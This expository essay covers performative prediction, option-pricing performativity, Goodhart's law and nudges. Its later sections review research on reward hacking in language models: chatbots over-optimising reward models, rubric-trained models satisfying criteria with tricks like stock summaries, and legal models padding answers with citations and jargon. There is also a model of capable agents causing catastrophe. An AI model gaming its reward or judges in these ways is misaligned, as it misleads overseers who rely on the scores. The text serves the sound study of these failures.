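*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) shows what can happen when a small change in the forecast makes the outcome jump. In a version of its example set in a seaside village, everyone goes to the beach if the newspaper predicts that less than half the village will go, and otherwise everyone stays at home. No forecast can come true. If the newspaper uses each day's turnout as its forecast for the next day, the beach will alternate between empty and full for ever. The best forecast is exactly half, which is still wrong by half the village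 every day.

### The mathematics of performative prediction

Machine learning usually assumes that data come from a source that the model does not affect. A model has adjustable settings, written θ, and training looks for the settings with the lowest average *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. Perdomo and colleagues let the source of the data depend on the model. Their *distribution map*, D(θ), gives the distribution of features and outcomes that results from using the model with settings θ. A model's *performative risk* is its expected loss on the data that result from its own use:

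$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

Here z is a single case and ℓ is the loss. The settings appear twice, because they affect both the predictions and the cases.

A model is *performatively stable* if no other settings would fit the data resulting from its use any better:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, which means comparing every model on the data that would result from using that model:

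$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A single forecast is enough to show the difference. Suppose a magazine tells its readers what share of them, θ, will buy a new phone. People like to own what others own, so the share who actually buy it is

$$s(\theta) = 0.2 + 0.5\theta.$$

Let y be 1 for a reader who buys the phone and 0 for one who doesn't, and let the loss be the squared error, (y − θ)². The expected loss is then

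$$s(1-\theta)^2 + (1-s)\theta^2 = s - 2s\theta + \theta^2 = 0.2 + 0.1\theta.$$

| Forecast | Readers who buy | Forecast minus result | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | −20 points | 0.20 |
| 20% | 30% | −10 points | 0.22 |
| 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 70% | +30 points | 0.30 |

The stable forecast is 40%, because 40% of readers then buy the phone and the magazine has no reason to revise it. The optimal forecast is zero, because it has the lowest expected error of any forecast. It is still wrong by 20 percentage points, since 20% of readers buy the phone, half as many as under the stable forecast.

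This happens because people are easier to predict when most of them do the same thing. When 40% of readers buy the phone, even the best forecast has an expected error of 0.24, because nobody can tell which readers will buy. When 20% buy it, this unavoidable error falls to 0.16, and the forecast of zero adds only 0.04 for being too low. A forecaster can therefore earn a better accuracy score by shrinking the group that the forecast describes, much as the hand-cream manager earned the overlap bonus by driving away older customers.

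The same score can also reward a forecast that makes the group bigger. If the share who buy is 0.4 + 0.5θ, the stable forecast is 80%, with an expected error of 0.16. The optimal forecast is 100%, which leads 90% of readers to buy the phone and lowers the expected error to 0.10.

An editor who cared only about the total could avoid the problem by scoring the magazine on the gap between θ and the share who buy. The stable forecast would then be best in both versions. But this would not help a bank or a hospital that needs to know which individuals will default or fall ill.

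Making two groups more different from each other can also increase accuracy. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show how stable and optimal predictions differ, and their equations also apply to two equally large classes of pupils. Suppose that 60% of one class and 40% of the other would pass an exam if nobody made a forecast. Pupils do better when their teachers expect more of them, which psychologists call the Pygmalion effect, so suppose also that each percentage point by which a forecast is above or below 50% moves the class's pass rate a fifth of a point in the same direction. The stable forecasts are 62.5% and 37.5%, and both come true. The optimal forecasts are about 67% and 33%, which lead to pass rates of about 63% and 37%. They reduce the expected squared error only from 0.234 to 0.233, but a process that optimises only for accuracy would still choose them, even though they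 lower the weaker class's pass rate.

### When retraining settles down

Firms often deal with changing data by retraining their models on the latest figures. If the magazine starts with a forecast of 0% and publishes each result as its next forecast, it will announce 0%, 20%, 30%, 35%, 37.5% and so on, approaching 40%.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always converges to a single stable point if

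$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

The *sensitivity*, ε, limits how strongly the data respond to the model. If the settings change by some amount, the distribution of the data changes by at most ε times that amount. The *strong convexity* of the loss, γ, sets a minimum on how sharply the loss curves upwards as the settings move away from their best values. The *smoothness*, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the settings change. Retraining settles down if people respond weakly enough to the model and the loss curves upwards sharply enough.

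For the squared error, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be below 1. In the phone example ε is 0.5, because each extra point in the forecast adds half a point to the share who buy. After k rounds, the distance from the stable point is at most

$$\left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^k$$

times what it was at the start. Here the distance halves every round, so after ten rounds the forecast is within 0.04 percentage points of 40%.

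Retraining can fail when the condition does not hold. Suppose an app predicts that a share θ of drivers will take the main road, and the share who actually take it is 1 − θ, because drivers avoid whichever road they expect to be busy. Here ε is 1. A forecast of 30% sends 70% of drivers down the main road, so the next forecast is 70%, which sends 30%, and the forecasts alternate forever. A forecast of 50% would be stable, but retraining never reaches it from any other starting point. An app that moved its forecast only halfway towards each new result would reach 50% in one step.

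The condition matters because it tells a firm whether its habit of retraining will ever come to an end. It does not say whether the firm will like the result. A second theorem gives some reassurance, because under similar assumptions the stable and optimal settings can differ by at most

$$\frac{2L_z\varepsilon}{\gamma},$$

where L_z limits how fast the loss changes with the data. This is most useful when the model has little influence. If each point in the magazine's forecast added only a twentieth of a point to sales, the stable forecast would be 21.1% and the optimal one 19.4%, and about 21% of readers would buy the phone in either case. With the original response, the theorem guarantees only that the two forecasts are within 50 points of each other. They are 40 points apart.

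The theory also assumes that the same model always leads to the same data, whatever came before. But past events affect how readers respond, and those who bought a phone last year may not want another. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that in the standard model of strategic classification, stable points can disappear altogether if even a small fraction of people do not respond strategically.

### Why a stable model can look right

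Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because using a stable model produces data that give no reason to doubt it. Suppose that bookshops stock a new novel only if a trade magazine predicts that at least half of their regular customers will buy it. If the shops stock it, 90% of those customers buy it; otherwise, 10% buy it somewhere else. Forecasts of 10% and 90% both come true, each with an expected squared error of 0.09. A magazine that always predicts 10% will have a perfect record and may never find out that the novel could have been a bestseller.

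*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that it is easy to check whether a model is stable. One trains a new model on the data that appear after the old one is in use, and sees whether the settings change. Checking whether a model is optimal is much harder, because one has to know what would happen under every other model. For example, the trade magazine would have to publish a forecast of 90%, with no evidence, to see what the bookshops did.

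Old records can sometimes take the place of such an experiment. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study cases in which a prediction affects the outcome but not the features behind it, as when a bank's estimate of risk determines a customer's interest rate. They train a second model to predict the outcome from both the features and the original prediction. This requires the bank to have kept its predictions. Even then, if the bank always gives the same prediction to customers with the same features, its records may not show whether a customer defaulted because of a low income or because of the interest rate the bank charged people with low incomes.

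The effects can be separated if the predictions include some randomness. It can also help if the bank uses a few broad risk grades. Customers with almost the same income may then fall into different grades and pay different rates, so any large difference in how often they default probably comes from the rates.

### Learning and steering

Let Risk(θ, D(φ)) be the expected loss of model θ on the data that result from using model φ. If φ is the model now in use, the performative risk of a new model θ is

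$$PR(\theta) = \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi)) + \big[\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))\big].$$

The two terms on the right correspond to two ways a firm can make its predictions more accurate. It can make the first term small by *learning*, which means fitting present conditions well, as redrawing a category does. It can make the second term negative by *steering* people so that they fit its predictions better.

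In the phone example, suppose the magazine has been announcing 40% and now switches to zero. This forecast is much worse under present conditions, so the first term rises from 0.24 to 0.40. But it also reduces sales, which makes the second term −0.20 and brings the total down to 0.20. An editor who tested the new forecast on last month's readers would reject it, but one who tried different forecasts on real readers and kept the most accurate would choose it.

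How much a firm can gain by steering depends on how far it can move people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's *performative power* as

$$PP = \sup_{f \in F}\ \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U}\mathbb{E}\big[\text{dist}(z(u), z_f(u))\big].$$

U is the set of people who deal with the firm, and F is the set of actions the firm could take. For each person u, z(u) is their current data and z_f(u) is what their data would be if the firm took action f. The formula averages the change across people for each action and takes the largest average. If the magazine currently announces 40%, it can change sales most by announcing 100%, which raises the share who buy from 40% to 70%. Its performative power over sales is therefore 0.3, as long as a higher forecast doesn't deter anyone from buying.

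Hardt and colleagues prove that the gain from steering is at most a constant times the firm's performative power. A firm without this power can do no better than learn from present conditions, like a small farm that has to accept the market price for its wheat. In their model, performative power is greatest for a monopoly that can treat each person differently. It falls when people have other options, and two firms that offer perfect substitutes both have none.

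Performative power measures what a firm could do, whether good or bad. A hospital whose warnings keep patients from falling ill again has a lot of it.

### How far a search engine can steer people

A researcher can find a lower bound on a firm's performative power by measuring how much one action the firm could plausibly take changes what people do. It is a lower bound because another action might have a larger effect. Hardt and colleagues did this for search adverts, using an effect that earlier researchers had measured. An advert's position changed its clicks by 0.0048 per appearance, or 21% of the baseline.

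In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) tested how the position of ordinary search results affects clicks. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their results whenever they searched, and it recorded about 57,000 searches over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place cut the clicks on it by 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. In searches where Google would normally show adverts or shopping boxes, moving the top result down and adding those elements cut its clicks by 66%. The effect of position seemed even larger on Bing, but participants used it too rarely for a precise estimate.

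People's clicks depend on the order of search results as well as on what they want. When a search engine predicts which result people will click and puts that result first, it makes the click more likely. Its click records will therefore overstate how well it predicts what people want.

The experiment copied the conduct in a real case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring Google's own price-comparison service in its search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the 66% figure to estimate how much of a rival service's traffic from search engines Google could influence. They suppose that 80% of this traffic comes through Google, that 70% of the visits from Google happen while the rival is in one of the top two places, and that the average effect in those places is four-fifths of 66%.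 The answer is

$$0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.66 \approx 30\%.$$

The 66% comes from an experiment, but the other three numbers are assumptions, so the 30% is only an illustration. Even so, the calculation shows what a regulator would need to find out. A search engine could have great power over its own users but little over a rival that gets most of its visitors from elsewhere.

### How this differs from Goodhart's law

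Performative prediction became a subject in machine learning only in 2020, with the first version of the paper by Perdomo and colleagues. Fybish and Susnjak reviewed 84 works on it. Kehrenberg and colleagues sort problems by how much is known about the distribution map. If a firm can simulate people's responses well, it can test many models without using them on real people. Otherwise it has to learn about the map by deploying models, which can be slow and may harm someone.

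Researchers also disagree about how to handle performativity. Fybish and Susnjak describe two views, following the philosopher Khosrowi. On the *mitigation view*, performativity is a distortion that the modeller should counteract. On the *appraisal view*, it can be good, depending on its effects. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because counteracting every effect could lose the benefits of a prediction that prevents harm, while choosing predictions for their effects could make them less credible. For example, readers would stop believing the magazine's forecasts if they learned that it had announced zero to improve its accuracy score.

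Kehrenberg and colleagues warn against seeing performative prediction as a new name for Goodhart's law, because a prediction can change the world without anyone manipulating a measure on purpose. The drivers who fill up the back road, for example, only want to get home. This is true, but it separates performative prediction only from the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. In Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, extremal and causal failures don't need a manipulator either.

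The two differ more clearly in the direction of the change. Goodhart's law is about regularities that collapse, whereas a performative prediction can weaken, strengthen or create one. The bank's prediction makes high-risk customers default more often, so the link between its risk scores and defaults gets stronger the more the bank relies on the scores.

The mathematical theory leaves out some other ways a description can change the world. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention the philosopher Ian Hacking's *looping effect*, in which classifying people changes them, which changes the category, which changes the people again. A fixed map from models to data cannot describe this well. They also mention the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's work on financial markets, where the use of a theory changes prices more than any particular prediction does.

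### A formula that changed its market

An *option* is the right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a fixed price within a certain time. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option should cost, which they had developed with help from Robert Merton. They reasoned that a trader can hold an option with a number of shares, and keep adjusting that number so that gains on one cancel losses on the other. Since this combination carries no risk, it should earn no more than a riskless loan. The option's price then follows from the share price, the fixed price, the time left, the interest rate and the share's *volatility*, which measures how much its price moves.

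Volatility is the only one of these that traders have to estimate. They can run the formula backwards to find the volatility that an option's market price implies. Suppose a share costs $100, the interest rate is zero, and an option gives the right to buy the share for $100 in a year. The formula gives a price of about $8 if volatility is 20% and about $10 if it is 25%. So if the option sells for $10, its *implied volatility* is about 25%. If the formula is right, all options on the same share that expire on the same day should have the same implied volatility, whatever their fixed price.

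MacKenzie (2003), in *An Equation and its Worlds*, recounts that Black and Scholes tested their formula on a small, informal options market in New York and found only a rough match. When an organised exchange opened in Chicago in 1973, prices there were initially even further from the formula. By the second half of the 1970s, the differences in Chicago had become too small to matter economically.

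One reason is that traders were using the formula. Black sold them sheets of theoretical prices, which they used to find options on the same share that were expensive or cheap relative to each other. They sold the expensive ones and bought the cheap ones to hedge their risk. This pushed prices towards the formula and helped it pass the test of equal implied volatilities. Nobody had to want the formula to be accurate, because traders could make money from every gap between the sheets and the market.

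The market also came to fit the formula's assumptions more closely. Black and Scholes had assumed that trading costs nothing, that anyone can borrow freely at the riskless rate to buy shares, and that there is no penalty for selling borrowed shares. MacKenzie says these assumptions were wildly unrealistic in 1973 but became much more realistic later. The formula contributed to this change by making options respectable. Many people had regarded options as gambling, but the Chicago exchange's lawyer recalled that this objection faded. The formula also gave sellers the confidence to charge less, which helped the exchange grow.

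MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, conclude that option theory succeeded because the market changed to fit it, not because it described an existing pattern. They add that this kind of influence has limits.

### The crash of 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6%. Since then, options on the S&P 500 share index no longer have equal implied volatilities, and those with a low fixed price imply a higher volatility than those with a high one. People therefore pay more for protection against a large fall than the price the formula gives. MacKenzie (2006) says option theory became "less true" after the crash.

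Using the theory may have contributed to this. Before the crash, many large investors used *portfolio insurance*, a technique based on option theory that limited their losses by selling as prices fell. If enough investors do this at once, their selling makes prices fall further, which leads to more selling. MacKenzie thinks portfolio insurance may have made the crash worse.

MacKenzie and Bamford, in *Counterperformativity*, treat the crash as their main example of a model whose use undermines its assumptions. The formula assumes that share prices move in many small, random steps. Traders could bring option prices into line with the formula by buying and selling options, but this did not make share prices move that way, and heavy selling of shares to limit risk could cause large jumps. Investors could therefore learn little from the close fit of the late 1970s about whether the formula would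 protect them in a panic.

### Objections to the story

Brisset (2017), in *On Performativity*, credits MacKenzie and Millo's article with spreading the idea that economics shapes the social world as well as describing it, but points out ways in which financial phenomena did not conform to option theory. Some evidence suggests that the fit was never perfect. Constantinides, Jackwerth and Perrakis report that implied volatilities on S&P 500 options were not quite equal even between April 1986 and the crash. They sloped moderately downwards or formed a shallow U. This weakens the claim that the crash broke a perfect match, but it does not contradict MacKenzie's account of the 1970s, which concerns options on individual shares.

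Mixon (2009) argues that the formula changed less than the story suggests. Options trading grew rapidly after 1973, but not every aspect of how traders priced options changed as sharply. Mixon thinks traders were already valuing options and covering their risks in similar ways, and the formula made their methods more exact. The new exchanges directly caused the boom, while the theory played an important supporting role.

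Falling trading costs might have caused both the boom in trading and the better fit. If the formula gives roughly the right price in a market where trading costs little, competition might have brought prices close to it as costs fell, even if nobody had owned one of Black's sheets. MacKenzie accepts that new technology and campaigners for free markets helped to make the assumptions more realistic, and nobody can rerun the 1970s without the formula to see how much difference it made.

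But cheaper trading cannot explain everything that happened. American rules prevented investors from buying shares entirely with borrowed money, although the formula assumed they could. Options market-makers obtained an exemption that let them borrow the full cost of the shares they held to cover their risk. To qualify, they had to keep their shareholdings close to the number the formula gave.

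## How hard the proxy is pushed

A close match can fail in extreme conditions. After the crash of 1987, for example, option prices no longer fitted the formula that had described them closely in the late 1970s. Someone who works hard enough to raise a proxy can bring about the extreme conditions in which it stops matching its target. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard and how widely a process searches for states that score high on the proxy. A shopkeeper who tries two window displays applies little of it, while a program that tries two million applies a lot.

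### Two claims in one law

Armstrong separates two claims that people call Goodhart's law. Let V be the true goal and U the proxy. The first claim is that maximising U leaves V lower than maximising V would. This is nearly a tautology, because nothing can raise V further than maximising V. The second claim is that maximising U hard enough will eventually make V fall, which is false for some pairs of U and V.

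To show this, Armstrong takes any pair for which the second claim is true and defines a new goal,

$$V' = 2U - V.$$

In ordinary conditions U and V are almost equal, so V′ is almost equal to them too, and U looks like an equally good proxy for either goal. But when V falls behind U, V′ gets ahead of U by the same amount. Armstrong's example is a nail factory where V is the number of real nails and U is the number of straight pieces of metal. With some invented numbers:

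| Pressure on the proxy | Pieces of metal, U | Real nails, V | V′ = 2U − V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Some | 200 | 180 | 220 |
| A lot | 400 | 150 | 650 |
| Extreme | 1,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

An owner who wanted V′ would have the reverse Goodhart problem and would welcome it. V′ is odd because people don't usually want to reward pieces of metal and penalise nails. So anyone who expects hard optimisation to end badly is relying on some knowledge of the true goal, as well as on the proxy being imperfect.

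Cautious proxies give a more natural example. Suppose someone wants the greatest total welfare but maximises the welfare of whoever is worst off. If nine people have 10 units each and one has 2, the total is 92 and the average is 9.2. Once the worst-off person has more than 9.2, the total must be above 92, and it has to keep growing as the proxy rises further. Pushing the proxy only a little is riskier. A policy that raised the worst-off person from 2 to 5 by reducing everybody else to 5 would cut the total to 50.

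There is a good reply to Armstrong's symmetry. Two quantities are usually unrelated unless something connects them, and a correlation under ordinary conditions is no reason to expect one far from those conditions. A powerful optimiser of U pushes the world far from them, so the correlation fails and V returns to whatever level it would have in an arbitrary state. V′ keeps rising only because its definition contains U, and few things people care about are defined by their proxies.

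This reply implies a loss only if V is higher now than it would be in an arbitrary state, which is plausible for most things people value. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) builds a mathematical model around this idea. The paper compares two robots. One moves at random, so it will fall over and do little harm. The other is superintelligent and pursues a randomly chosen objective, so it may change the world beyond recognition. The paper calls an outcome catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold set between these two cases.

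They then give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent that maximises almost any fixed objective about outcomes will cause a catastrophe, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable outcomes, even with the same flawed proxy.

### Why the curve turns

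If optimising a proxy moderately helps but optimising it hard does harm, there must be a turning point. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) attributes this turning point to competition for resources. In its model, people value several attributes of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, increasing one attribute eventually requires reducing another.

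In their example, the designers of a website that recommends content care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares can total at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, the site trades them off evenly, and none can fall below zero.

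| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the true value gained per unit of resources spent on it. If V is true value and C is the resources used, the sensitivity of attribute i is

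$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial s_i} \Big/ \frac{\partial C}{\partial s_i},$$

which in this example is 1/(2sᵢ). At the start it is 1/2 for revenue and 1/14 for diversity, so moving resources from diversity to revenue does a lot of good. When every attribute reaches 5, all the sensitivities are 1/10 and nothing more can be gained by moving resources. The proxy gives no weight to diversity, however, so the optimiser carries on. The last step in the table raises the proxy by only 1% and costs 1.86 of true value, almost half as much as the whole move from 10 to 14.

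They prove that if such a process converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible level. They also prove that true value will fall below any given level if some omitted attribute can fall far enough and a condition called *compactness* holds. Roughly, compactness means that any change to the world, taken far enough, becomes either impossible or bad.

Neth argues that compactness is too weak a condition, because the harm still depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. If the website had started with 3 of each attribute, for a total of 12, it would have finished better off, at 14.14, even though compactness holds. He argues that the condition is also too strong, because it rules out any measure of value with a lower limit. If we convert true value to a scale from 0 to 1 without changing the ranking of worlds, the optimiser does what it did before and the outcome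 is just as disappointing, but compactness no longer holds.

Neth proposes a simpler condition, *minimal balance*, which holds if at least one omitted attribute is above its lowest level in every best feasible world. Maximising the proxy then cannot lead to a best world. This seems the better foundation, because we only need to know something about the best worlds, not measure how bad the others are. But it leaves open whether the final state is worse than the starting point, so Neth's general result relies on a stronger condition that involves the present world.

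### Fences and early stopping

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) give a geometric explanation in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The paper represents each way the program could behave as a point in a many-sided shape, and each reward as a direction through that shape.

A two-dimensional example is a walker in a fenced field who wants to get as far north as possible but follows a compass that points 40° east of north. In the open field the error hardly matters, because each metre walked still takes the walker 0.77 metres north. At a fence, the walker has to turn and follow it in whichever direction makes progress by the compass. If the fence runs 20° south of east, each metre along it counts as 0.34 metres of progress by the compass but takes the walker 0.34 metres south. The compass is as accurate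 as before, but the fence now blocks every direction that makes progress both by the compass and to the north.

More pressure makes this more likely, because on a longer walk the walker meets more fences, and after each turn makes less progress by the compass per metre. But a turn need not be harmful. If the fence had run 10° north of east, following it would still have taken the walker north. Karwowski and colleagues found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments, which used several kinds of simulated environment. They created the proxies by mixing the true reward with a random one, so we can't infer from this figure how often real proxies fail.

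They also worked out when to stop. Suppose we know that the proxy's direction is within some angle θ of the true one. The optimiser should stop as soon as

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin\theta \times \text{strength of the proxy},$$

where the strength is the gain per unit of distance when nothing is in the way. For a compass that may be wrong by up to 40°, the limit is 0.64 metres of progress per metre walked. The fence that runs south of east offers only 0.34, so the walker rightly stops there.

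The rule is pessimistic, though, because the walker knows only that the compass may be wrong by 40° in either direction and has to allow for both. The walker would also stop at a fence running 20° west of north, which offers 0.5 metres of progress by the compass, although following it leads almost straight north. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the proxy's error is larger than assumed, the guarantee no longer holds.

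### Rare errors of enormous size

Stopping early limits how far the optimiser goes. Developers of chatbots often use a similar safeguard. They train a *reward model* to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the chatbot to score highly on it without changing too much from the original version. The usual measure of change is the *KL divergence*. If Q(x) is the probability that the original gives answer x, and P(x) is the probability that the new version does, then

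$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. Asking the original chatbot for two answers and keeping the higher-scoring one gives a divergence of about 0.2, and keeping the best of 8,192 answers gives about 8.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this safeguard may not work if the reward model occasionally makes huge errors. They treat the score as true quality plus an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance that it exceeds a cut-off t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Suppose a chatbot behaves normally almost all the time but occasionally gives an answer whose error is above t. The table compares a heavy-tailed case, where an ordinary answer has a 1/t³ chance of such an error, with a light-tailed one, where the chance is e⁻ᵗ.

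| Cut-off for the error | How often the chatbot now exceeds it | KL divergence, heavy-tailed | KL divergence, light-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 answer in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 answer in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The average score rises by at least 10 in all four cases, but the chatbot's answers are no better. The chatbot has to change a great deal to get this increase if the errors are light-tailed, but if they are heavy-tailed, it can do so with smaller and smaller changes by making rarer and more extreme mistakes. Kwa and colleagues prove that, in the heavy-tailed case, some policies are no better than the original in true quality even though their average score is as high as you like and their divergence is as close to zero as you like. Training may not find such a policy, but the penalty would not prevent it from doing so.

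They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. When they tested two publicly available reward models, the scores looked light-tailed.

This is puzzling because Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported in 2023 that chatbots optimised against reward models got better and then worse. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those models were related to the quality of the answers. In their example, true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores answers correctly if they are more than one standard deviation from the average, but adds an error with a standard deviation of 2 to the rest. Answers that score above 1 have an average true quality of 0.74, while those that score above 4 average only 0.32. Nearly all of the top scorers are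 mediocre answers with large positive errors, because these are far more common than exceptional answers.

### What recent experiments found

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study methods that generate several answers and use a proxy to choose between them, such as keeping the best of n. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as the pressure increases. It can therefore keep improving, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline from the start. A proxy can also be wrong without doing any harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overstates the quality of every answer by the same amount, and so ranks the answers correctly.

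In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to satisfy lists of criteria for good medical or scientific answers. A cheap AI judge decided which criteria each answer met. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge from a different developer, which cost about 20 times as much, graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's grades rose and then fell.

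On medical questions, both judges' scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's rose to 72%. On scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. The stronger judge also makes mistakes, but a constant bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rises.

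The criteria had stayed the same throughout training, and many of them, such as "well-organized", applied to almost every question. A model can satisfy that criterion by opening every answer with a tidy summary, whatever the rest of the answer contains. Yang and colleagues therefore left out a random selection of criteria at each step, so that no single trick would always be rewarded. Leaving out about half reduced the fall on scientific questions from 21.5 points to 16.4.

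Decline can also begin almost at once. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a model trained to answer legal questions. On a test of 84 questions, it got 42 right after 15 training steps, 37 after 30 and 28 after 45, while the proxy reward went up. The run lasted 476 steps, and by the end the model's answers were longer and had more citations and legal jargon. On a larger set of 320 questions, it got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and only four right that it had previously answered incorrectly.

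How far one can safely push depends partly on how much evidence went into the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers, using the judgements of a much larger model as the truth. Their theory gives a ceiling on the true gain of

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

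Here σ is how much answers vary in true quality, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The smaller of the pressure and the logarithm of the evidence limits the gain.

In the experiments, the best gain that each reward model could produce grew in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, and the fitted curves explained about 95% to 99% of the variation. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the divergence K in step with log M, so each extra unit of divergence calls for about 2.7 times as many comparisons. Pushing harder without collecting more comparisons risks over-optimising the proxy. The experiments used a model in place of human judges, and people may be less consistent.

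### What this means for small pushes

A small push usually leaves the world close to the conditions in which people saw the proxy and target go together. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, near the starting point, raising the proxy also raises true value if the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivity and the optimiser does not waste resources.

The first condition matters a good deal because a compass that is wrong by more than 90° leads the walker south from the first step, however small that step is. The legal model may have had this problem, since its accuracy was already falling when the recorded KL divergence was below 0.01.

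Small pushes that help at first can do harm as they accumulate. Suppose the website raises revenue and engagement by 0.1 each at every step. The first step increases true value by 0.17, and the next 39 steps also increase it. The 41st lowers true value by 0.004, too little for anyone to notice, but the 60th lowers it by 0.89. Every step adds the same 0.2 to the proxy, so someone who looked only at the size of the steps could not tell the helpful ones from the harmful ones.

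Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest periodically replacing the proxy with one made up of the attributes that currently matter most. If the optimiser moves slowly enough between updates, each round is an improvement. Neth objects that people would have to measure every attribute and how much each one matters, and that anyone who could do so would not have needed a proxy.

Updating the proxy may also help for less time than one would hope. In an experiment reported in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), researchers repeatedly corrected a proxy that gave each answer a single score. Each correction restored its agreement with an expert model's judgement, but the model in training over-optimised the new version within 200 steps. A proxy that had also learned from the expert's written comments held up better.

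Neth prefers *chill optimisation*, his term for pushing the proxy until things seem to be getting worse, then stopping to look for a better one. This requires only a rough sense of whether true value is rising or falling. That isn't precise enough to pick out the website's 41st step, but the curve is so flat near its peak that stopping five steps late would lose only 0.11 out of 20. Small steps help mainly by giving people time to notice a decline, which is useful only if somebody is looking at something other than the proxy.

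## Nudges and their side effects

If the hand-cream firm wants to raise the overlap between its profile and its customers without changing anything else that matters, it has to win buyers who are in the profile and will be glad they bought the cream. Everyone outside the profile has to carry on as before. So do the new buyers in the rest of their lives, which rules out a student who spends next week's bus fare on the cream. The effect also has to last, or the firm will have to keep repeating the campaign.

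The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define a *nudge* as any feature of how a choice is laid out (its *choice architecture*) that predictably changes what people do, while leaving all their options open and their economic incentives much the same. One such feature is which box on a form is already ticked. A nudge must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level in a canteen is a nudge, but banning junk food isn't, because it removes an option.

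This definition restricts the means used, but not their side effects. The slogan "Not your mother's hand cream" is a nudge because it forbids nothing and doesn't change the price, even though it drives away 40 older customers. Closing the shop next to the retirement flats is not a nudge, because the people who live there can't easily avoid the effects.

### How far nudges move people

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) combined 447 results from 212 publications and reported an average effect of d = 0.43, meaning that the averages of the nudged and un-nudged groups differed by 0.43 standard deviations. If outcomes follow a bell curve, about 67% of people who were nudged score above the average of those who weren't, compared with 50% if nudging had no effect.

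The average is probably too high, because studies of nudges that work are more likely to be published. Mertens and colleagues detected this publication bias, but considered it moderate and based their main conclusion on the uncorrected figure. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, averaged over many statistical models of the bias and estimated the effect at 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, used three other corrections and got −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08.

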